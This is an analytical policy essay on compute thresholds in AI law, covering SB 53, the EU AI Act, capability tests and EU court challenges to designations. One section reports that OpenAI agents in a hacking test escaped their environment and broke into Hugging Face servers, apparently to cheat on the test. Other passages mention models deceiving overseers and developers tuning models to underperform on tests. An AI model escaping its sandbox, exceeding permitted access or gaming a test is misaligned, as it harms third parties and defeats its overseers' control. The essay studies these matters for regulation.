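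Inference compute does not count at all. Yet a developer or user can often get better results from an unchanged model by letting it reason for longer or try more often. Take a task at which a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and somebody can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure would usually be lower. The method also works only where successes are easy to tell from failures, as they often are in programming, mathematics and hacking.

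*Beyond Training* describes two other ways in which capability has moved beyond the training run. Developers build software around a model that gives it tools and a memory, and they compress models until they run on ordinary computers. The paper suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one go might need only 10^24 when it can use a lot of inference, though this is an illustration and not a measurement. The paper also says the claim that training compute determines capability is false at the frontier. "Determines" is indeed too strong, but the Llama scores show that capability is still related to training compute.

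Legislators would find it hard to add inference to the count. A developer cannot know before training how much its customers will use a model, and a large total may only mean that the model is popular. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At a billion 500-token answers a day, that comes to 10^23 operations a day and reaches 10^25 in 100 days, even if people use the model only for recipes and homework. Inference per task would be a better indicator of capability, but somebody would have to monitor individual requests to measure it. *Beyond Training* notes that this raises more serious privacy problems than watching training runs. It finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, though none would be adequate against a state that was running the model itself.

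Developers could also arrange their training so that a capable model stays under a legal line.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents running on two unreleased models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only inside the test. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion on its own. KQED reported that OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its testing.

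OpenAI made the incident public itself, though California's SB 53 did not require it to tell the state. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

That phrase could easily suggest the compute threshold. However, SB 53 also sets conditions for what counts as a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

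- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

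The Institute for Law & AI compared the incident with these categories and found that three of the four do not apply. The third comes closest because OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but nobody was killed or injured. The second does not apply because the attack did far less harm than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires. The institute considers that threshold exceptionally high for such a light reporting duty. It thinks the incident may have met some elements of the fourth category, but probably not all. The exception for tests might not have applied, since OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Someone would still have had to show both deception and increased catastrophic risk.

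So the incident was not reportable because it did not meet the harm conditions. None of the four categories requires the developer to have released the model, so deployment was not the reason. Compute may also have excluded the incident. 凤凰网 reports McCandlish as saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left it outside regulation. AI laboratories generally keep their training compute secret, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out without a figure for the two models. But lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have made the incident reportable, because it would still have failed the harm conditions.

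*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to make developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI's suggested definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It does not mention deaths or a minimum amount of damage. This narrow definition benefits OpenAI and might leave out other ways of losing control of a model, but it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

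Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. Wiener has a good case, because SB 1047 would have required a report of an incident that merely increased the risk of critical harm, for instance because a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested. But it too covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so whether it applied would have depended on the missing compute figure.

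While legislators were considering SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the reports as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". The final definition mostly covers severe events, but a near miss can be high-risk without being severe. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement referred to dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped from test environments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

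The incident gives mixed evidence for the second link, between capability and danger. The models had to be very capable to do what they did, which supports the link. But the danger also depended on how OpenAI had set up the test and how closely it was watching, and no one could have learned either from the models themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* had warned in January that harm can arise even from a model that a company never puts into an outside product. It recommended that auditors examine a company's hardware and management as well as its models.

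### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply to most of these criticisms that they never offered compute as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler called it an initial filter and expected evaluations to assess the risk. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls training compute "a workable proxy" for the frontier but wants definitions that change over time and focus on capability. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds in general as often imperfect but necessary, and say that policymakers may have to replace the metric as well as the number. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft of that report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argued that governments use imperfect thresholds in every other field because thresholds keep rules proportionate. It also warned that fixed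 numbers are especially likely to become obsolete.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, argues that better algorithms let small developers match the previous year's best models, but also let the largest developers build better ones. New and dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in models trained with a great deal of compute, which a threshold can catch, and spread later to models trained with less. This gives regulators time to learn what the abilities are and prepare for their spread.

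The argument is sound as a claim about ranking, and Nesov's guess that Anthropic's largest models are also its most compute-intensive is consistent with it. But a law sets its threshold at a fixed number of operations, and a model can rank near the top and still fall below that threshold. If McCandlish is right, this happened repeatedly in 2026 at one of the leading companies.

It is acceptable for a first filter to flag many harmless models, since a later evaluation can clear them. The largest Llama 3 model is still above the European threshold although newer models far surpass it, but this only creates some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody then evaluates it. The European threshold does fairly well by this standard, because it is ten times lower than the American one and the European Commission can designate models below it.

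California and New York use compute more as the definition of a covered model than as a first filter. Officials in either state cannot extend the law to a particular model below 10^26 operations because of its capabilities. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A second stage of regulation, after the compute filter, would depend on findings about what a model can do. For example, Fortune reported that less than a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on it. Neither state requires any specific test that would produce such findings.

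The evidence for using training compute as a filter is strongest at the lower end. None of it suggests that a model trained with 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the European threshold, can compete with the best models, so exempting most universities and small companies still looks safe. Nearer the frontier, a threshold has to sit below the compute that the best models need, and efficiency gains shrink that margin every year. If training efficiency triples every year, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute that today's best models need would begin to miss equally capable models after about two years.

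## Where the line is drawn and how it is moved or replaced

A fixed compute threshold in legislation goes out of date in two ways. Better training methods let developers build strong models with less compute than the threshold, while bigger budgets and cheaper chips put ordinary models above it. Raising the threshold excludes more ordinary models but also more strong ones, and lowering it covers more of both. Debates about where to set the threshold therefore tend to become debates about what to measure instead.

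### How many models are above the line

The fullest public list comes from Epoch AI. By June 2025 it had found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and one from the oil company Aramco. The count is uncertain because Epoch AI labels only nine of its estimates "high-precision" and has no estimate for eight of the models. It included those eight because their performance, or their developers' hardware, made a smaller training run unlikely. It could not rule out another 22 models, so the true number may have been as high as 55.

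Developers announced about two such models a month in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that pace, there would be nearly 70 by now.

The count above 10^26 is much smaller, and the models in it have changed as estimates were revised. The 2025 list included xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the line, at 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates put three models above the line, including GPT-4.5 but not Opus 4. Because the count is so small, a revised estimate that moves one model across the line changes the total by a third or more.

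Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these totals will grow. They first project the compute available for all AI work, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case. They then assume that 40 per cent of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

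| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Not all of these models would fall under a given law, since some, for instance, will be released only in China. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model.

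Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. This was a mild test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years, so later data are more informative. The forecast for 10^25 looks good, since adding two models a month to the 33 in June 2025 gives 45 by the end of that year, which is their median forecast. The forecast for 10^26 looks much too high. They expected 24 models by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI estimated in May that there were three.

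Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also overestimated the count, projecting about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and about 10 even in its conservative scenario. Secrecy explains some of the shortfall, but if McCandlish is right about Anthropic's 2026 models, the forecasts also overestimated how fast ordinary frontier releases would grow.

A fixed threshold would still come to cover a large number of models, even if this happens later. Epoch AI expects over 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528, and concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers or keep raising the threshold. On Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would cut the 2028 total from 165 models to 81, and raising it to 10^27 would cut the total to 27.

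### A line that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning suggest instead setting the line relative to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could announce that for the next three months the rules will cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing one. The last column of the table shows that this approach covers a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

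The column for the relative threshold counts only each year's new models, while the other two are running totals, so comparing 15 with 165 exaggerates the difference. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, and 34 above 10^26. These yearly counts are still two or three times the count under the relative threshold, and they are rising.

A simplified version of their calculation shows why the relative count holds still. Let T be all the compute used to train released models in a year, and let s be the share of it that goes into the largest run, so that the largest run takes sT. Models within a factor of ten of the largest use about 90 per cent of T between them. If such a model uses on average 40 per cent as much as the largest, then

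number of covered models ≈ 0.9T ÷ (0.4 × sT) = 2.25 ÷ s

T cancels out, so the count depends on how concentrated the industry is, which changes more slowly than its spending. If the industry trains with four times as much compute next year, the largest run grows fourfold, the line rises with it, and the count stays the same. With s at 16 per cent, near the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning assume, the formula gives 14 models. It gives 22 with s at 10 per cent, and 7 or 8 with s at 30 per cent.

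Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a single release can move the threshold sharply. Before Grok 3 came out in February 2025, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 would have raised it ninefold for every developer, to 4.6 × 10^25, and a new model the size of GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) would have gone from well inside the rules to outside them. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may be keeping secret.

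According to Kumar and Manning, the choice between an absolute and a relative line depends on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute level of compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative line suits dangers that appear first in the largest models and that society then learns to handle. It is a poor fit for lasting dangers, because a model that can guide a novice through making a virus can still do so after ten better models have appeared.

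The relative line also moves away from such models quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4.4 each year, which would raise the line about 19-fold over two years. The compute needed for a given capability would fall about 8-fold over the same period if efficiency kept improving at the 2.8-fold yearly rate estimated for 2012 to 2023. A capability that sits exactly at the line today would then be about 150 times below the relative line, but only 8 times below a fixed one.

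### Who may change the number

In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a dangerous model needs less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more firms can afford 10^25 operations. The article leaves the Commission to decide how to weigh these reasons against each other.

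The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A new threshold could therefore be in force within half a year of the Commission settling on it.

California's officials can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. Their first yearly review is due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature acts on it and follows the calendar of SB 53, which was signed in September and took effect the next January, a new definition would apply from January 2028. By then, at the efficiency rate above, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen to about a third.

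According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, which would have allowed faster updates than new legislation, although they expected the definitions to become outdated. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

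The difficulty of updating a threshold set in law may be tolerable for a state. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists this difficulty among the law's faults as a model for Congress, and notes that California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. Congress passes far fewer, so a threshold in a federal statute could easily outlast its usefulness. The original FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Department raise its threshold but not lower it.

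### California's review and OpenAI's request

The first serious attempt to rewrite SB 53's scope came before that yearly review. In September 2026 Newsom ordered a wider study of the state's AI safety laws, and on 18 November the Government Operations Agency published it as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield, who works on legal design for AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

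The recommendation would have the state take over from companies in setting baseline standards that, in the words of the Governor of California's announcement, "all AI companies must follow". Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Taken literally, this would end the use of a compute threshold to decide which companies the law covers, and would bring in thousands of firms that have never trained a large model. But the announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which implies some line between those and other models. A sensible bill would probably give every company a few simple duties and require the expensive testing only for models above some kind of threshold. The announcement's list of recommendations does not include a figure for one.

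Newsom's successor and the legislature will do the drafting. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office. A week before the review came out, Ziosi and her co-authors wrote about the design decisions that will shape California's approach for years, putting first the choice of which companies to cover.

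OpenAI had asked for a different extension in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face. It was the first major laboratory to call for changes to SB 53, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The request concerns when the duties begin. Constantin mentions no change to the compute threshold, so models below it would remain outside the law at every stage.

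### The American dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold. Its June framework for governments (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute.

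By October a bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress, according to David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI. In a post on X, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, in remarks reported by EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 for leading models, and that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms can.

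Sacks has a strong case against a rule whose only condition is 10^25 operations. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $12.5 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price falls every year. Fixed costs for audits and reports weigh more on a small firm.

The objection mostly fails against the June framework. A start-up that trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, earned $40 million and spent $150 million on research would meet the compute condition but neither financial condition. The heavy duties would fall instead on the rich laboratories that Sacks expects to benefit. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether the bill kept the company test. Both reports of Sacks's remarks describe the dispute purely in terms of compute and mention no such test.

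His point about "eventually" has some merit even with the revenue test. As 10^25 operations become cheap, the compute condition will exclude fewer and fewer companies, until almost any business with $500 million in AI revenue and its own model is covered. That could include large software firms that are not trying to reach the frontier. They would hardly be start-ups, but their models might well pose little catastrophic risk. The yearly review is supposed to deal with this.

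Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is weaker than it seems. It may be right for the very largest runs, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast has two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026. But Anthropic is concerned with the most efficient runs, and if several models that advanced the frontier this year used fewer than 10^26 operations, as McCandlish says, then 10^25 is within a factor of ten of the compute used to train some of the world's best models.

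Both sides have a stake in the rules. Anthropic already does much of what its framework would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Sacks belongs to the industry of start-ups and investors he speaks for. OpenAI has avoided the dispute over the threshold number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a federal proposal that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's framework. It finds that the proposal gives far more detail on overriding state law than on defining thresholds or methods of measurement.

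### Testing capability directly

The obvious substitute for a compute threshold is a test of the capabilities that concern regulators. Such a test can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, a distilled copy of a frontier model, or a model made by a method nobody foresaw. It also excludes a model that is large but not very capable.

Full test results come too late for precautions during training, although developers can test partly trained versions. Relying on tests is also circular, because someone must first decide which of the many thousands of existing models to test.

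Capability test results are not precise enough for a legal threshold. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves at least half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. A model whose true success rate is 50 per cent could score anywhere from about 40 to 60 per cent by chance. With 400 tasks, the range is still about 45 to 55 per cent. The rule would also have to specify how many attempts the model gets, since repeated attempts can raise the score substantially.

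A developer just below such a line can stay there by giving the model fewer attempts or poorer tools, or by training it to do badly on material that resembles the test. It can also avoid testing the model thoroughly, which takes less effort and is almost impossible to prove. A secret test, like the White House's, makes deliberate tuning harder but also leaves honest developers unsure what is being tested.

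The tester has to be someone other than the developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. Any of these bills would make a capability trigger more credible than it is now, but that might take time, since most of the SAFE draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

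### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the main case for the entity-based approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They propose placing duties on the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of on particular models, and suggest annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the author notes in Ziosi's report.

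Rules that cover companies handle several cases that are difficult for model-based rules. A covered company stays covered if its next model takes 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26, or if it distils a model, moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or keeps a system for its own use. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and their compute is unknown, but OpenAI is clearly a large AI developer.

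Like any size test, a spending threshold misses efficient newcomers such as DeepSeek and covers big firms from other industries. A laboratory that spent $200 million well would fall far below a $1 billion threshold, while a retailer that spends $1.2 billion a year on recommendation software and demand forecasts would exceed it. This is a good reason for Anthropic to keep a compute condition alongside the financial ones.

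A company knows its research budget before the year begins, earlier than it knows the compute total of most individual models. It knows its revenue only after the year ends. Accountants and tax authorities already check both research spending and revenue, so a regulator would start from audited books rather than a developer's own count of operations. However, companies have some discretion over whether to count a new data centre, a chip lease or an engineer who spends half their time on search as AI research. A company spending $1.05 billion could get under a $1 billion threshold by booking $60 million elsewhere. It could also split its business in two, though California's law blocks this for revenue by adding up affiliates.

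Developers are less likely to make real cuts in revenue. A company that earns $490 million from AI will not turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. A developer might, however, cut compute if its planned run is just over the threshold. Heim and Koessler were right that a large cut in compute produces a worse model, but a small cut has almost no effect. By the scaling rule for loss, trimming a run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 0.95 × 10^26 would raise the loss by only about half a per cent. If the duties ever become heavy, models will probably cluster just under the compute threshold.

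### Counting users

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible triggers by whether they describe the developer, the cost, the model or its impact. The number of users is the simplest measure of impact, and the European Commission already considers it when making designations. It covers services that many people depend on, however much compute they use, and it suits harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation or bad advice.

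For catastrophic risks, the number of users is close to useless as a main trigger for designation. One user is enough to misuse a model that can help design a weapon, and an unreleased model that escapes from a test has no users. The number is also available only after release.

The company has records of how many people use its service, and outsiders can check them roughly against web traffic and app downloads. The developer of an open model doesn't know how many people use it, because they can run copies on their own machines. A service just below the user threshold could stay there by counting accounts more narrowly, or by selling through resellers whose customers don't appear on its books. It would be unlikely to turn users away, because its business depends on them.

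### Combining the tests

Whether a law requires all of its conditions or only one matters as much as the figures it sets. If a law requires two conditions, a company can escape it by avoiding the one that is easier to avoid, but if either is enough, the company has to avoid both. Anthropic's June test requires a company to meet the compute condition and at least one of the two financial conditions. The table applies four rules to five invented companies.

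| Company | Largest training run | AI revenue; AI research spending | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Anthropic's June test | Research above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 4 × 10^25 | $40 million; $150 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Software group | 1.5 × 10^25 | $2 billion; $600 million | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laboratory without products | 8 × 10^25 | None; $3 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
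| Fast-growing laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million; $900 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Efficient laboratory | 5 × 10^24 | $50 million; $200 million | No | No | No | No |

The fourth company shows a drawback of Anthropic's proposal that has been overlooked in the argument with Sacks. In California, the company would have the basic duties whatever its revenue. Under the June test, it would have no duties until its revenue or research budget grew large enough. Lowering the compute threshold extends the law to more models, but adding a company test exempts developers with small revenues and research budgets. California's two tiers avoid this exemption because the company test there determines only how heavy the duties are.

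For the first four companies, a two-step combination would work better than any single column. Developers above a compute line as low as 10^25, or with a research budget above $1 billion, would have to file a notice and run a basic set of capability tests. The test results, not the developer's size, would then determine whether the expensive duties apply. The start-up would pay for one round of testing, a real but limited burden that public money could partly cover.

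The fifth company falls outside all four rules even if its model is nearly as good as the best. Any numerical threshold low enough to include it would also include many harmless developers. The remaining option is for an official to designate it individually on the evidence of its model, as the European Commission can. A company designated this way has a reason to object and can direct its objection to the official who made the decision.

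## How companies contest a designation

In the European Union, a provider that objects to a designation can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the Commission's decision. In California and New York, no official decides that a company is a frontier developer, so a company that objects has to challenge the law itself. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on either kind of challenge to a frontier AI rule. The best guide to the likely outcome is how judges have treated companies that contested similar designations under other laws.

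### Reaching the General Court

A company needs a decision that it can challenge. It has one if the Commission has designated its model, or has rejected its argument that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is an exception. A company that crosses the threshold without arguing for an exception probably has nothing to challenge until the Commission takes a further step, such as fining it.

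The company has about two months and ten days to sue after it receives the decision. If its model is designated on 1 March 2027, the deadline is about 11 May, almost four months before the company can ask for a reassessment. It therefore has to decide whether to sue before it knows if the Commission will reverse the designation.

Suing does not suspend the duties either. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, asked the court to suspend its designation under another EU law until it ruled on the case. The court refused in February 2024, five months before its ruling. If a company wins, the court annuls the decision, and the Commission must address any gap this leaves. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, the higher court, but only on points of law.

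The useful precedents come from two laws on internet platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts competition duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services businesses use to reach their customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts duties concerning illegal content and other social risks on "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both laws, like the AI Act, rely heavily on numerical thresholds. The table lists five General Court rulings and the time from designation to judgment in each case.

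| Company | Contested status | Designated | Ruling | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Gatekeeper (TikTok) | September 2023 | 17 July 2024 | 10 | Lost |
| Zalando | Very large online platform | April 2023 | 3 September 2025 | 28 | Lost |
| Amazon | Very large online platform | April 2023 | 19 November 2025 | 31 | Lost |
| Meta | Gatekeeper (Messenger, Marketplace) | September 2023 | 3 June 2026 | 33 | Lost on Messenger, won on Marketplace |
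| Apple | Gatekeeper (App Store, iOS) | September 2023 | 8 July 2026 | 34 | Lost |

### Rebutting a presumption

ByteDance's case matters most for AI developers, because the DMA's presumption works much like the AI Act's. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched position. These conditions are qualitative, but the Commission may presume that a company meets all three if it has a market value of at least €75 billion and has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years.

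ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds, and TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. But it argued that these figures were misleading, because its market value came mainly from China and its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, the threshold the DMA sets as an alternative to market value. It also said that many TikTok users were on other platforms, where businesses could reach them, and that TikTok was a challenger whose main features Meta and Alphabet had copied in Reels and Shorts.

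The court rejected all three arguments, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). It held that ByteDance's high global value and large European audience showed that the company had the money and the potential to earn more in Europe. TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, even though its users had accounts on other platforms and rivals had imitated it. The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none affected the outcome.

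The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024) also allows a company to use arguments that are not expressed in figures, provided that they relate directly to the presumption. Otherwise, the judges noted, one of the presumptions would be impossible to rebut in practice. But the company bears the burden of proof and must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, so raising doubts is not enough. The court drew this standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA.

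The Court of Justice heard ByteDance's appeal on 12 May 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) described it as the first gatekeeper appeal to reach the court. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reported that, according to ByteDance's lawyer, 70 to 80 per cent of TikTok users also used other platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance also complained that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers, and the Commission answered that the law was meant to catch platforms before they became untouchable.

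On 15 October Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. The legal scholar Schrepel (2026) criticises his opinion in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Biondi keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard, which he says requires "genuinely compelling" arguments without easily identifiable weaknesses. He would also require the Commission to open an investigation before rejecting arguments that meet the standard. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when Schrepel wrote.

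Schrepel objects that this standard has no basis in earlier case law. In a search of 1,061 judgments, he found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. In ordinary EU competition cases, the authority has to prove its case, and a company can bring new evidence to court. Biondi reads the DMA as requiring the company to prove its case instead, and to submit all its evidence with its notification.

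Article 52 of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, similarly requires an AI provider to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is "exceptionally" free of systemic risk. It omits the DMA's word "manifestly", so a provider has some room to argue for a lower standard. But the AI Act is stricter in that the provider has to demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risk, whereas a company under the DMA has to cast enough doubt on the presumption to get an investigation. Article 52 has no such intermediate stage.

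Poor benchmark results should be admissible because they bear directly on whether a large compute total has produced a highly capable model. Evidence that the model is useful to hospitals would probably be inadmissible. The DMA likewise excludes arguments about the economic benefits of a company's conduct.

Timing could be a bigger problem for the provider. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi on the DMA, an AI provider that had to notify the Commission before its model existed may struggle to argue that the Commission must consider later test results. The Commission has said, however, that it may consider them.

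### Disputing the count or the threshold

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed the Commission's count of its users. It sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of its monthly users, more than 83 million. Based on the value of other sellers' sales, Zalando put the relevant figure at about 30 million, below the threshold of 45 million.

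Zalando lost because it could not tell which users had seen other sellers' offers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025). Without that information, the Commission was entitled to treat all 83 million users as having seen them. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarises the six grounds of Zalando's appeal, one of which is that the General Court reversed the burden of proof.

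AI developers could have the same difficulty with compute. Suppose a laboratory used 1.6 × 10^25 operations on a project and claims that 0.7 × 10^25 of them were exploratory research, which the European guidelines exclude. The model's total would then be 0.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If the laboratory's records did not separate the two kinds of work, the Commission could cite Zalando and count all the compute. It is uncertain whether the court would apply its reasoning about users to compute, but a laboratory with separate records would avoid the dispute.

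Companies can also dispute whether several products should count as one. Apple objected when the Commission treated the versions of its App Store for different devices as a single service. The court sided with the Commission because all the versions connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The ruling gives some support to the Commission's practice of treating successive versions of an AI model as one model, although the Commission groups models by their pre-training run rather than their purpose.

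Amazon went further than the others and challenged the threshold itself. It argued that the DSA's rules for very large platforms violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and the right to equal treatment. The General Court agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's business and could be expensive, but held that the interference was justified. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025) explains that legislators have broad discretion, and that a threshold of 45 million users is "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate" for preventing risks to society. Amazon has appealed (Tar, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, 2026).

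A developer that called 10^25 operations a poor measure of danger would therefore probably lose. Its argument would be slightly better than Amazon's, since having more users directly exposes more people to illegal goods, while more compute only tends to make a model more dangerous. But the AI Act's threshold, though cruder, is easier to defend because the Act lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, and the DSA has no such provision for a platform above 45 million users.

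### Winning on the reasons

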